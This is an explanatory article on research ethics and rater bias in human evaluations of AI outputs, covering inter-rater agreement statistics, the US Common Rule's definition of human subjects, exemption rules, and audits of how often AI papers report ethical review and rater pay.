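# Ethical review and rater bias in human evaluations of AI outputs

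## What is a human evaluation of AI outputs, and why does it need an ethical check?

A human evaluation of AI outputs is a study in which people judge what an AI system has written, said or drawn, and a team uses their judgements to measure the system. The people are called raters, and each thing they judge, such as a single reply or a whole conversation, is called an item. Teams run these studies because automatic scoring works poorly on open-ended output. A good summary, for example, can take thousands of forms, and no single reference text covers them all.

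Some teams now use an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person or alongside one. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found AI judges in 46% of those from 2025 and human raters in 43%. Human ratings still matter a great deal because the obvious way to check an AI judge is to compare its ratings with people's, but only 16% of the 2025 papers made that comparison.

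A human evaluation can harm its raters, underpay them or leave them uninformed. It can also produce a score that depends more on the study's design or choice of raters than on the AI system. These ethical and measurement problems overlap more than one might expect.

### One small evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot's replies are unsafe. The team first writes a protocol, a plan that covers the items, instructions, raters, pay, safeguards and analysis.

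Reiter's lecture slides, *Human Evaluation*, give a random sample of the test data as the default way to choose which replies to judge. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases, while safety failures tend to occur in rare ones. Adding hard cases on purpose helps, but it changes what the score means. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an evaluation of this kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress and found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the then-new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The company had picked conversations likely to draw bad replies, and it warned that error rates on them did not represent ordinary traffic. The result therefore compares two models on hard cases and does not measure how often a typical user gets a bad reply.

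Next come the instructions, which need to define terms such as "unsafe". *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against "offensive language". If the instructions don't specify whether a reply breaks that rule by quoting a slur to explain the word's history, each rater will decide on their own.

Then the team recruits a rater pool, the people who will supply ratings. Crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms, are the easiest to find. Colleagues and students are the cheapest. Specialised work calls for experts, and sometimes the right raters are the system's users. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people judged long generated texts. Of the papers that described their raters, half used experts, 31% used students,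 and 13% used the papers' own authors, who presumably knew which result they wanted.

Raters also need a format for their answers. In the same 284 papers, the most common was a yes/no judgement (26%), followed by a choice between two outputs (22%), a Likert scale, with graded answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (22%), and a numeric score (21%). A yes/no question suits the chatbot team because it gives a rate directly. A choice between two replies would show which one raters consider safer, but both could still be unsafe. Reiter considers ratings and rankings the easiest formats and perhaps the least meaningful, so he asks people by default to mark specific errors in the text.

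Finally, the team collects and combines the judgements. Mei and colleagues found that most papers don't explain how they settle disagreements, and that majority vote is the most common method among those that do. The typical study is small, with a median of three raters and 170 items. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

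### How far do the raters agree?

Suppose the chatbot team has two raters judge the same 100 replies. Each rater flags 10 as unsafe, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters give the same judgement. The raw figure here is 0.90, which sounds excellent. But two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. If both had flagged 10% of replies at random, they would both flag a given reply with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is the share of the remaining room that the raters filled:

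kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Here 0.44 is a fairer description than 0.90 because, as the table shows, at least one rater flagged 15 replies but both flagged only 5. The team's headline unsafe rate is therefore 5% if a reply counts as unsafe only when both raters flag it, and 15% if one flag is enough.

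A kappa of 0.44 is hard to judge. Researchers often attach labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa, but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that the thresholds are not universally accepted. Raw agreement is no easier to interpret on its own. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on 71–77% of replies. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician rejected half the replies, but about 0.19 if each rejected a fifth.

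Kappa can also be hard to interpret when raters give almost every item the same answer. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical question-answering dataset in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of question-answer pairs, almost the same as in the chatbot example, but kappa was −0.011. Each rater had approved 95% of the pairs, so they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one answer dominates, was 0.894 on the same ratings. Dismissing the kappa as an artefact seems too generous, at least for a safety team, because the raters almost never rejected the same pair, so their ratings are poor evidence that they could recognise a bad one. *BanTMedQA* reports all these figures and rightly does not claim high chance-corrected agreement.

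Even a high kappa wouldn't show that the raters were correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters can agree while misreading a concept in the same way. Trying to raise agreement can also make the measurement worse. One researcher they interviewed had been coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team chose to judge longer stretches of text to raise agreement, but then could no longer count how often a lawyer repeated the same insinuation, even though repetition was part of what made the stereotype harmful.

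### Three reasons for a split verdict

The two raters in the example disagreed on 10 replies, and kappa doesn't show why. The cause might be noise, such as a slip, inattention, or random clicking. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Showing the same person the same item twice is an easy way to estimate this noise, but few studies do it. Harvey and colleagues report that, of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, 56 measured this kind of consistency.

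The cause might instead lie in the study itself. Design bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by the instructions, the layout, the order of items or the scale. Oesterling and colleagues describe safety datasets that show raters a user's question together with the chatbot's reply but allow only one label. Some raters will then mark a good refusal as unsafe because the question was vile. Agreement falls if only some raters make this mistake, but if they all make it, agreement is high even though the score is wrong. Adding more raters helps average out noise, but it doesn't remove design bias.

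Raters sometimes disagree because they hold different views. One person considers a joke about religion harmless and another considers it an attack, though both have read the instructions carefully. A majority vote discards these differences, but *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which introduced the term "human label variation" for them, argued that researchers should keep them in the data as information.

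The right remedy depends on why raters disagree. Training and quality control can reduce noise, and faulty instructions need to be rewritten. If raters hold different views, someone must decide whose view the score should represent. These causes are hard to separate in practice, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, because clarifying a vague rule often means taking sides on a question of values. Mistaking one cause for another can also cost raters money. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who treated low agreement as error, then rejected the work of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them. Where the instructions or items were at fault, this penalized raters for a problem they hadn't caused and left it unfixed.

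### The Belmont principles and the ethics board

Researchers who study people already have a framework for their duties to participants. Its best-known statement is *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The report followed abuses such as the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease progress.

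The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited. It requires that people take part voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits, and minimizing likely harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Under this principle, the commission warned against choosing subjects for their "easy availability" or because they are easy to manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the research question.

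An ethics board is a committee that reviews studies involving people against standards like these. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes IRBs as university-level committees that check research proposals, and notes that US rules require their approval for most research with human subjects. Whether a rater legally counts as a human subject is a separate question, and a surprisingly hard one. Boards elsewhere follow much the same principles. Reiter says that approval at the University of Aberdeen takes weeks even for a straightforward study, and that the rules for companies are weaker. Critics complain that the process is bureaucratic and slows down harmless social science. Shmueli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well boards work, but say that glaring ethical lapses have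 been rare since 1974.

### Why ethics and bias belong in one check

A review board looks after the raters, and a statistician could in principle check the ratings separately. It can be worth examining the two together because the same decisions affect both.

Fatigue is the clearest example. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, raters gave the same label an average of about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row, rising to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch on, mostly in two of the three raters, and kappa fell most steeply in those batches. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect from raters who have stopped paying close attention. Limiting session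 length would protect both the raters and the data.

There is less evidence on distress. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), toxic content upset raters and reduced the time they were willing to work. It is less clear whether distress also changes the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that strain on raters shifts their judgements of AI replies. This is plausible but untested, and the paper's evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where the strain is well documented.

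A safeguard for raters can sometimes bias the score. Respect for persons requires that raters be free to stop at any time. If the raters most upset by the chatbot's worst replies leave, those who remain will be less easily upset, and the chatbot's unsafe rate may fall even though its replies haven't changed. The team must still let people leave, but it has to record who left and at which items. It will only think to do so if someone has read the consent form and the analysis plan together.

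Recruitment raises the same issue. Reiter says ethical researchers avoid "strongly encouraging" students to take part. Such pressure is coercive, and students who feel they can't refuse their lecturer may also feel they shouldn't criticise the lecturer's system.

The choice of raters also determines what counts as a correct answer. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had each compared the same pairs of AI replies. To avoid breaking ties arbitrarily, Jha looked only at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% they picked opposite winners. Both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. But Jha estimates that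 with ten models, changing the raters would reorder the ranking 86% of the time.

Averages don't help a team that needs a verdict on each reply, as safety teams often do. Using an AI judge doesn't remove the need to choose between crowdworkers and experts either. All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so whether an AI judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the team hired.

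## Are raters human subjects in the legal sense?

A US ethics board has legal authority over a rating study only if the federal regulations called the Common Rule apply to it. For them to apply, the study must be research, its raters must be human subjects, and the work must fall under federal jurisdiction, usually through funding. Most university studies of AI systems are clearly research. Whether the raters are human subjects is disputed, and the answer depends mostly on how one reads the word "about" in the rule's definition of a human subject.

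### The definitions

The Common Rule is subpart A of part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives its wording after the last major revision. That version still appears to be in force. HHS was directing researchers to it in February 2025, and the government's online code, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, listed the same sections in June 2026.

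Section 46.102 defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can qualify, depending on their purpose. A university team that compares two chatbots to learn something general about them is doing research. A product manager who has colleagues rate the same replies only to choose which version to ship probably isn't.

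Shmueli and colleagues point out that publication doesn't determine whether a study meets the legal definition of research, because a study can aim at general knowledge and never reach a journal. Coursework usually falls outside the definition, but students who later decide to publish can have trouble using their data. The University of Michigan lets them apply for permission to use existing data. Winthrop University doesn't approve studies retroactively, so its students may have to collect the data again.

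A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator doing research either

- (i) obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person, and uses, studies or analyzes it, or
- (ii) obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject. Shmueli and colleagues count posting a task on a crowdwork platform and collecting the answers as interaction, so practically every rating study involves it. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulations of a person or their surroundings for research purposes. A team that shows a random half of its raters the new model's reply first, to see whether order affects their verdicts, is arguably intervening. But interaction is enough for clause (i), so the rule can still apply to a team that only asks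 questions.

Private information includes information about behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to be watching or recording. It also includes information that people gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the investigator could readily work out whose it is.

Clause (ii) may cover more rating studies than it seems. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, sends researchers a permanent worker ID with every completed task. Amazon links that ID to the worker's name, email address and bank account, and Shmueli and colleagues conclude that the ID is identifiable private information. On this view, raters can be human subjects even if the team asks them nothing personal. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's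 Crowdworkers*, accept that teams hold some data about workers in order to pay them, but focus instead on the data that the team analyzes to reach its conclusions.

The text seems to favour Shmueli and colleagues, since obtaining identifiable private information is enough to satisfy clause (ii). It is less clear that a researcher could "readily" identify someone from a worker ID, because Amazon holds the account details. Shmueli and colleagues cite 2013 work in which a web search for a worker's ID could turn up that person's product reviews.

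### What makes information "about" a rater?

The Common Rule has no definition of "about whom", and universities have filled the gap in incompatible ways.

University of Washington guidance quoted by Shmueli and colleagues says that asking people what they think about something, or how they do something, usually yields information about them, while asking for facts unrelated to them does not. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS IRB Guidance Document About Whom Survey Interview* takes nearly the opposite view, that asking for opinions doesn't make a study human subjects research if the opinions concern topics other than individuals. The University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* likewise excludes data about "something else (such as a product or service)", which reasonably describes a chatbot's reply.

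Kaushik and colleagues found a similar split in 2022. Whittier College's board cited interviews with students about cafeteria menus as an example of work that may not involve human subjects. Loyola University's board asked researchers whether they would publish or present the data, and whether their methods involved interacting with participants or accessing identifiable private information. If both answers were yes, the project was human subjects research, whether or not the data was about the participants.

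### Research subjects or research staff?

Shmueli and colleagues concluded that the status of crowdworkers "can, in some cases, be a gray area". They worry that a judgement can reveal something about the person who makes it. Deciding which posts are hate speech may show a worker's politics, and labelling emotions may show their mood or personality. They put evaluation tasks at medium risk of exposing sensitive information, above factual labelling and below writing tasks. Mechanical Turk also records how long each worker spends on a task, and some researchers analyze those times.

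They did not classify every crowdworker as a human subject, warning that a blanket ruling might have a "chilling effect" on university researchers and put them at a disadvantage to companies. They advise assessing the risks to workers under the Belmont principles whether or not the law requires a board to review the study. This is good advice because the legal category is a poor guide to risk. It may cover a rater who answers a harmless question about their own reading habits but exclude one who reads graphic abuse all day to score a model.

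Kaushik and colleagues want a clearer rule for who counts as a human subject. They describe Shmueli and colleagues as suggesting that all crowdworkers are subjects, which overstates what Shmueli and colleagues suggest. In Kaushik and colleagues' view, people are human subjects when researchers collect information about them and analyze it to reach general conclusions. The workers were clearly subjects in an experiment they give as an example, which paid one group of crowdworkers to write questions about a passage and another to write questions that would fool an AI model, then compared how the two groups behaved. The workers were also clearly subjects in a study where each person wrote seven truths and seven lies, and the researchers analyzed deception by age and gender.

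Things are different when a team hires workers to label the parts of speech in a text so that a model can learn from the labels. The labels come *from* the workers, but they are *about* the text. Kaushik and colleagues defend this distinction with an argument from symmetry:

1. Researchers sometimes do such labelling themselves. One team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justify a label, for example, while another team did its own highlighting.
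2. The status of a task should depend on what the task is, not on who does it. So the researcher and the crowdworker are either both subjects or both members of the research team.
3. A researcher who highlights passages isn't experimenting on herself. And if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every laboratory would be one.
4. So crowdworkers who do this work are extra research staff.

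An obvious objection is that the law often treats people who do identical work differently, as with employees and independent contractors. Kaushik and colleagues reply that prior agreements change what a worker is owed but not what the activity is.

The argument is convincing when a researcher could take the rater's place, as when checking a date against an encyclopedia, which anyone competent can do. It is harder to apply to preferences, because a researcher who reports which of two replies she likes better adds only one opinion, and she probably doesn't resemble the chatbot's users. The team hired raters to stand in for those users, and Kaushik and colleagues describe typical human subjects as representative samples of a population. By their standard, many preference raters look more like subjects than staff.

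In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for a wider definition of participants that includes people who "provide or contribute information to researchers", even if the information is not about them. McKee thinks recent incidents in crowdsourced data work are a strong reason to include crowdworkers, who would then receive protections and oversight. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language processing, instead lists annotators and human subjects separately in its research checklist.

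Kaushik and colleagues agree that crowdworkers need protection, but they want it to come from employment rules and workplace safety law. If those laws don't cover a team's raters, correctly classifying them as staff may leave them with less protection than human subjects would get.

### One rating task in three versions

Suppose a university team hires 300 adults to judge two chatbots' answers to the same 200 questions, and plans to publish the results.

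In the *fact check*, raters compare each answer with an encyclopedia, and the team reports each chatbot's error rate. In the *preference study*, raters choose the answer they like better, and the team reports how often each chatbot wins. In the *age comparison*, raters also give their age, and the team reports whether older and younger people judge differently.

The table applies each reading to the three versions.

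| Reading | Fact check | Preference study | Age comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyola University: interaction plus publication | Subjects | Subjects | Subjects |
| University of Washington: opinions usually count | Not subjects | Usually subjects | Subjects |
| Naval Postgraduate School: opinions on other topics don't count | Not subjects | Not subjects | Probably subjects |
| Shmueli and colleagues: case by case | Probably not, unless the team obtains worker IDs | Grey area | Subjects |
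| Kaushik and colleagues: what the data and analysis are about | Not subjects | Depends on the conclusion | Subjects |

Interpretations of the legal definition differ most on the preference study. If the team uses the choices only to rank two chatbots, a board that reads the definition strictly could treat them like any other labels, but a conclusion that people prefer shorter answers is a claim about people. In practice, though, even a win rate is hard to interpret as anything except a claim about what people like.

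Research on rater bias can turn raters into human subjects. If the team added a question about age to the fact check and tested whether older raters miss more errors, the raters' work would barely change, but the analysis would now be about them, and they would become subjects under nearly every reading of the definition. The same is true of studies of design bias. A team that randomly assigns raters to two sets of instructions and compares their verdicts is running a randomized study of how people rate, which Kaushik and colleagues treat as a clear case of human subjects research.

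It is less clear whether routine quality checks make raters human subjects, since agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa also describe how raters behave. But Kaushik and colleagues count creating and refining a study's instruments and metrics as staff work, which would presumably include checking agreement on a single dataset. A paper that concluded that tired raters agree less would be about the raters. A team can easily move from checking quality to studying its raters, because it may notice an odd pattern only after collecting the ratings. A team that might want to study its raters should therefore ask its ethics board before collecting anything.

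A team can sometimes avoid review by never asking raters their age. This creates a bad incentive, because without that information the team can't find out whether age affected the ratings.

### Two actual board decisions

Ohio State University's ethics board classified a study much like the fact check as "Not Human Subjects Research". *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding unsupported claims in chatbot conversations. For the test of this method, three linguistics undergraduates labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations, deciding for instance whether a reference document supported or contradicted each claim. The researchers used these labels to score language models and to look for errors in existing datasets. Every reading in the table except Loyola's would lead to the same classification, provided the team's records on the students don't count as identifiable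 private information.

Brown University's review board decided that *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) didn't meet the federal definition of human subjects research because its primary aim was to study language models. This decision is harder to explain, because the study gave people clear, irrelevant or misleading instructions for a simple reasoning task, collected 597 responses through Mechanical Turk, and compared them with language models' responses.

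Yet several of the study's main findings are about people. Participants mostly ignored irrelevant instructions and did the reasoning task anyway, but they followed misleading ones faithfully. Webson and colleagues urged other researchers to measure human behaviour instead of assuming it. The researchers varied what participants saw, analyzed what they did, and drew general conclusions from it, so the participants were subjects under the test that Kaushik and colleagues propose. "Primary aim" isn't part of the definition in section 46.102, although a board could argue that the human results served only as a baseline for the models.

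The two decisions show that a team can't safely predict its own board's answer from the text of the regulation, though they are too few to show how boards usually rule.

### Splitting a study in two

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. Clause (i) applies when an investigator both obtains information about people through interaction and uses or analyzes it. AI researchers often divide those jobs between teams, so the clause may not cover either team.

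Research that would need ethical review if one team did all of it may not need review if two teams divide the work. Suppose one team pays crowdworkers to write questions, trains a model on the questions, and publishes the dataset with random codes in place of the workers' IDs. A review board may decide that this team has no human subjects because it analyzed the questions and not the workers. A second team then downloads the dataset and studies the workers. It may not need review either, because it has never interacted with the workers and can't identify them.

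Kaushik and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Geva and colleagues used public datasets with anonymized worker codes to test whether models trained on some workers' writing failed on other workers' writing. Geva's team also trained a model to recognize which worker had written a given text.

Removing names reduces the risk that the second study will expose someone, but it doesn't change how the first team treated the workers, which a review board may never have checked. Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2020 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers also developed categories of offensive language to classify what people wrote. Someone could later use such data to infer which workers were inclined to use, or good at using, particular kinds of insult.

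A single team can also exploit the loophole. In the age comparison, it could submit a first protocol that collects ratings and ages but analyzes only the ratings. It would then remove the identifying details and submit a second protocol to analyze the anonymous ages. The raters' experience would be identical, and possibly neither protocol would need approval.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to "uses, studies, or analyzes" in clause (i). They explain that a team would then need approval before collecting a dataset for release if others could use it to ask questions about the workers, even if the data were anonymous. The change wouldn't stop a team that keeps its data private and splits its own study, so they also suggest that boards review linked studies together as a portfolio, an idea borrowed from drug development. Researchers would have to say in advance what questions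 they might ask of the data, which is difficult in a field where questions often come later. They would also have to return to the board as their questions changed. Kaushik and colleagues also want HHS to publish guidance on what "about" means.

The "releases" amendment would send a lot of low-risk work to ethics boards, because almost any dataset that keeps each rater's answers, as researchers on human label variation recommend, could support a study of its raters. That may be acceptable if the boards can exempt such work quickly. The government doesn't seem to have adopted the amendment, since Stanford University's *Human Subject* (2021), a page the university updated in May 2025, quotes the definition without the extra word.

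### Exemption, and who may confirm it

A study whose raters are human subjects doesn't necessarily need full board review. Both sides of the dispute expect most crowdwork studies to qualify as exempt research, and two of the exemption categories in section 46.104 fit rating studies best.

The first category covers research that involves only surveys, interviews, educational tests or observation of public behaviour. The second covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, such as having them play an online game or solve puzzles. In either category, the study must also meet at least one of these conditions:

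- The team records the data so that nobody can readily identify the subjects.
- Disclosure of the answers wouldn't reasonably expose subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The data is identifiable, and a board carries out a limited review of the privacy safeguards. One experienced board member can do this.

An ordinary age comparison should easily qualify as a benign intervention. Evaluations of unsafe replies are harder to fit into this category, because the intervention has to be brief and harmless, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". A team that shows raters a chatbot's worst abuse can hardly claim that. The survey category has no such condition, so the team might argue that rating is a kind of survey. Whether a distressing study gets a full review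 could then depend on the choice of category, which seems a poor basis for the decision.

Deception causes a similar problem. If a team lets raters believe they are chatting with a person when they are chatting with an AI system, the study counts as a benign intervention only if the raters agreed beforehand that the team might mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's purpose. Neither category covers surveys of children.

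According to HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, federal regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, or require a second person to be involved. Kaushik and colleagues and Shmueli and colleagues both tell researchers that only an ethics board can confirm an exemption, which is too strong as a statement of federal law. HHS does recommend that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it accepts that an institution could write a yes/no checklist and let researchers start as soon as they have filed it. This guidance cites the section number from before the 2018 revision, but the revised section doesn't name a decision-maker either.

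Local rules can be much stricter. The University of Virginia requires its board to review such studies and forbids investigators to "self-exempt". The University of Southern Maine's *Exempt Determinations* (2022) assigns the decision to a compliance administrator or designees. According to Ohio State University's *Exempt Research*, a decision typically takes about three weeks, and exempt studies that involve interaction still normally need the participants' consent.

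Universities also differ on who may make the earlier decision that a study has no human subjects. The University of Washington's *Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) is a worksheet that researchers may complete themselves and keep to show journal editors and conference organizers. At the Naval Postgraduate School, only the board's chair and vice chairs can decide. A team with collaborators at several universities may want to ask each one who makes the decision there.

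Studies with human subjects that don't qualify for an exemption go to the board. Its chair or an experienced member can review some minimal-risk studies alone, but only the full board can reject one. The board has at least five members, including someone from a nonscientific field and someone unaffiliated with the institution. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the study minimizes risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design". A board therefore has legal grounds to object to a rating study, at least when bad design exposes raters to needless risk.

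### Companies and other countries

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Nearly all US universities apply it to their other studies too, as Shmueli and colleagues note, so their researchers can't avoid it by finding a private sponsor.

A company that pays for its own evaluation is usually outside the rule because there is no federal involvement. The same raters could judge the same replies for a university and for an AI company, and only the university would have to consider whether they were human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues attribute this difference to the definition of research, which they say typically excludes work in industry, but the regulation's wording suggests otherwise. A company's study can easily be "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the rule's definition of an institution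 includes private entities. If the company accepts a federal grant for the study, the rule can apply. The Food and Drug Administration also has its own definitions of research and human subject for the activities it regulates, which could matter to companies testing medical AI. State and local laws that give subjects extra protection also remain in force.

Some companies have set up ethics boards voluntarily. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes one at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, called the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. It reviewed the study before raters began judging the toxicity of text from language models. The raters were contractors from a pool of 49 on Google's internal labelling platform. Some US university boards would have considered this work outside their remit, because the raters might not count as human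 subjects under a strict reading of the Common Rule.

The weakness of such committees is their limited independence. McKee points out that a company's commercial interests can conflict with its duties to participants, and that it has far more money and legal expertise than they do. Companies may also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, whose legal language may scare them out of reporting harm even when the agreements allow it. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest and requires at least one member from outside the institution. Companies not covered by the rule can adopt the same safeguards but don't have to.

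The rule still covers a federally supported US study that hires raters abroad. An agency may accept another country's procedures in place of the American ones, but only if they protect people at least as well. Foreign laws that add protections also apply. Shmueli and colleagues report that many countries modelled their regulations on the American ones but differ in how they enforce them.

The UK and the EU rely less than the US on a single definition of a human subject. Neither has a general equivalent of the Common Rule for non-medical research, so the duty to seek ethical review usually comes from universities, funders, health services or national laws. Data protection law imposes some similar duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ratings and ages stored under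 a traceable worker ID would normally qualify, and companies have to comply whoever pays for the study. But these laws govern how a team handles raters' data and don't generally require an ethics board to approve the rating task.

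## How often do teams report ethical review?

Most papers that rely on human raters don't mention an ethics board. In four audits of AI research, between 2% and 26% of papers reported any ethical review. Papers mention pay more often than they used to, and more often than they mention review. But the audits counted different things, and none could show whether a review had taken place.

### Audits of papers from 2015 to 2023

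Shmueli and colleagues searched the 2015–2020 proceedings of three language-processing conferences and found 703 papers that used crowdworkers. Only 14 (2%) mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board. They counted 122 (17%) as mentioning pay, including any paper that gave the price of a task or simply declared that the wages were ethical. Many papers gave only the cost per task or for the whole dataset, so readers can't tell what workers earned per hour.

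The lack of reporting about review boards matched what the field was teaching. Shmueli and colleagues quote 2020 course slides from Carnegie Mellon University with the claim that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" because it isn't an experiment with human subjects.

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) studied papers from machine learning conferences. They use "data enrichment" to mean labelling, judging or writing data for AI systems. They searched for words such as "annotator" and "rater", then read the matching papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had 143 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 10% reported ethical review, 8% reported consent and 24% reported pay.

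Hawkins (2023) reports that only 5% of crowdsourcing papers at ICLR from 2018 to 2022 disclosed any ethical oversight. Yet ICLR's code of ethics has listed annotators as an example of human subjects since 2021, and authors are supposed to assess and report whether they need approval. Psychology papers that used crowdworkers disclosed ethical review far more often.

McKee had a language model read 9,556 papers from NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, published between 2021 and 2023. It identified 838 that contained new data from human participants. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethical review, 17.5% informed consent and 24.6% compensation. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of these papers reported review and 43.8% reported consent, compared with 9.9% and 2.6% at AAAI.

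### Two audits from June 2026

Mei and colleagues provide the newest figures on ethical review, and their audit deals most directly with human evaluation. They read 284 papers from a sample of 356 at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11% reported anything about an ethics board's decision, and 29% anything about pay, while 35% named the recruitment platform and 52% included the instructions to raters.

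The readers used a lenient standard for these figures, counting any information at all without judging whether it was adequate. But they coded only the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would have missed a review that covered a later one.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cover far more papers in *Who Annotates in NLP?* but don't count ethical review or consent. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. A task here means one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so a paper can contain several. Some tasks evaluate AI outputs, and others build datasets or measure how well people perform. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

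The share of tasks with no information about compensation fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025. Part of this drop came from a rise in tasks recorded as unpaid, from 9.0% to 15.3%. The model was instructed to record a task as unpaid whenever the authors did the work themselves. Papers gave a rate or sum for 31.8% of recent tasks, up from 18.1%. For just over half of recent tasks, they either gave no information about pay or reported only that raters were paid.

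Papers still rarely report raters' demographics. They gave raters' ages for 7.3% of recent tasks and gender for 8.3%, up from about 1% each, and political orientation for 14 of 1,901 tasks. Reporting of education rose from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the model recorded education as reported whenever a paper's raters counted as highly expert, and such raters became almost twice as common. The rise may therefore reflect a change in who did the rating more than an improvement in reporting.

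Studies that evaluate a model's output report less than studies that build a dataset, and the gap persisted throughout the period. They more often leave out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control. These omissions are surprising, since the ratings often support the paper's main claim. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that authors may often rate outputs themselves without saying so.

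### Why the percentages don't form a trend

| Audit | What it counted | Who extracted the details | Review reported | Pay reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and colleagues | 703 crowdsourcing papers, 2015–2020 | The researchers | 2% | 17% |
| Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 143 NeurIPS crowdsourcing papers, 2018–2021 | The researchers, after a keyword search | 10% | 24% |
| McKee | 838 NeurIPS and AAAI papers with new human data, 2021–2023 | A language model | 25.8% | 24.6% |
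| Mei and colleagues | 284 papers with human evaluation of long texts, 2024–2025 | The researchers | 11% | 29% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 1,901 rating and labelling tasks, 2022–2025 | A language model | Not counted | 63%, including unpaid work |

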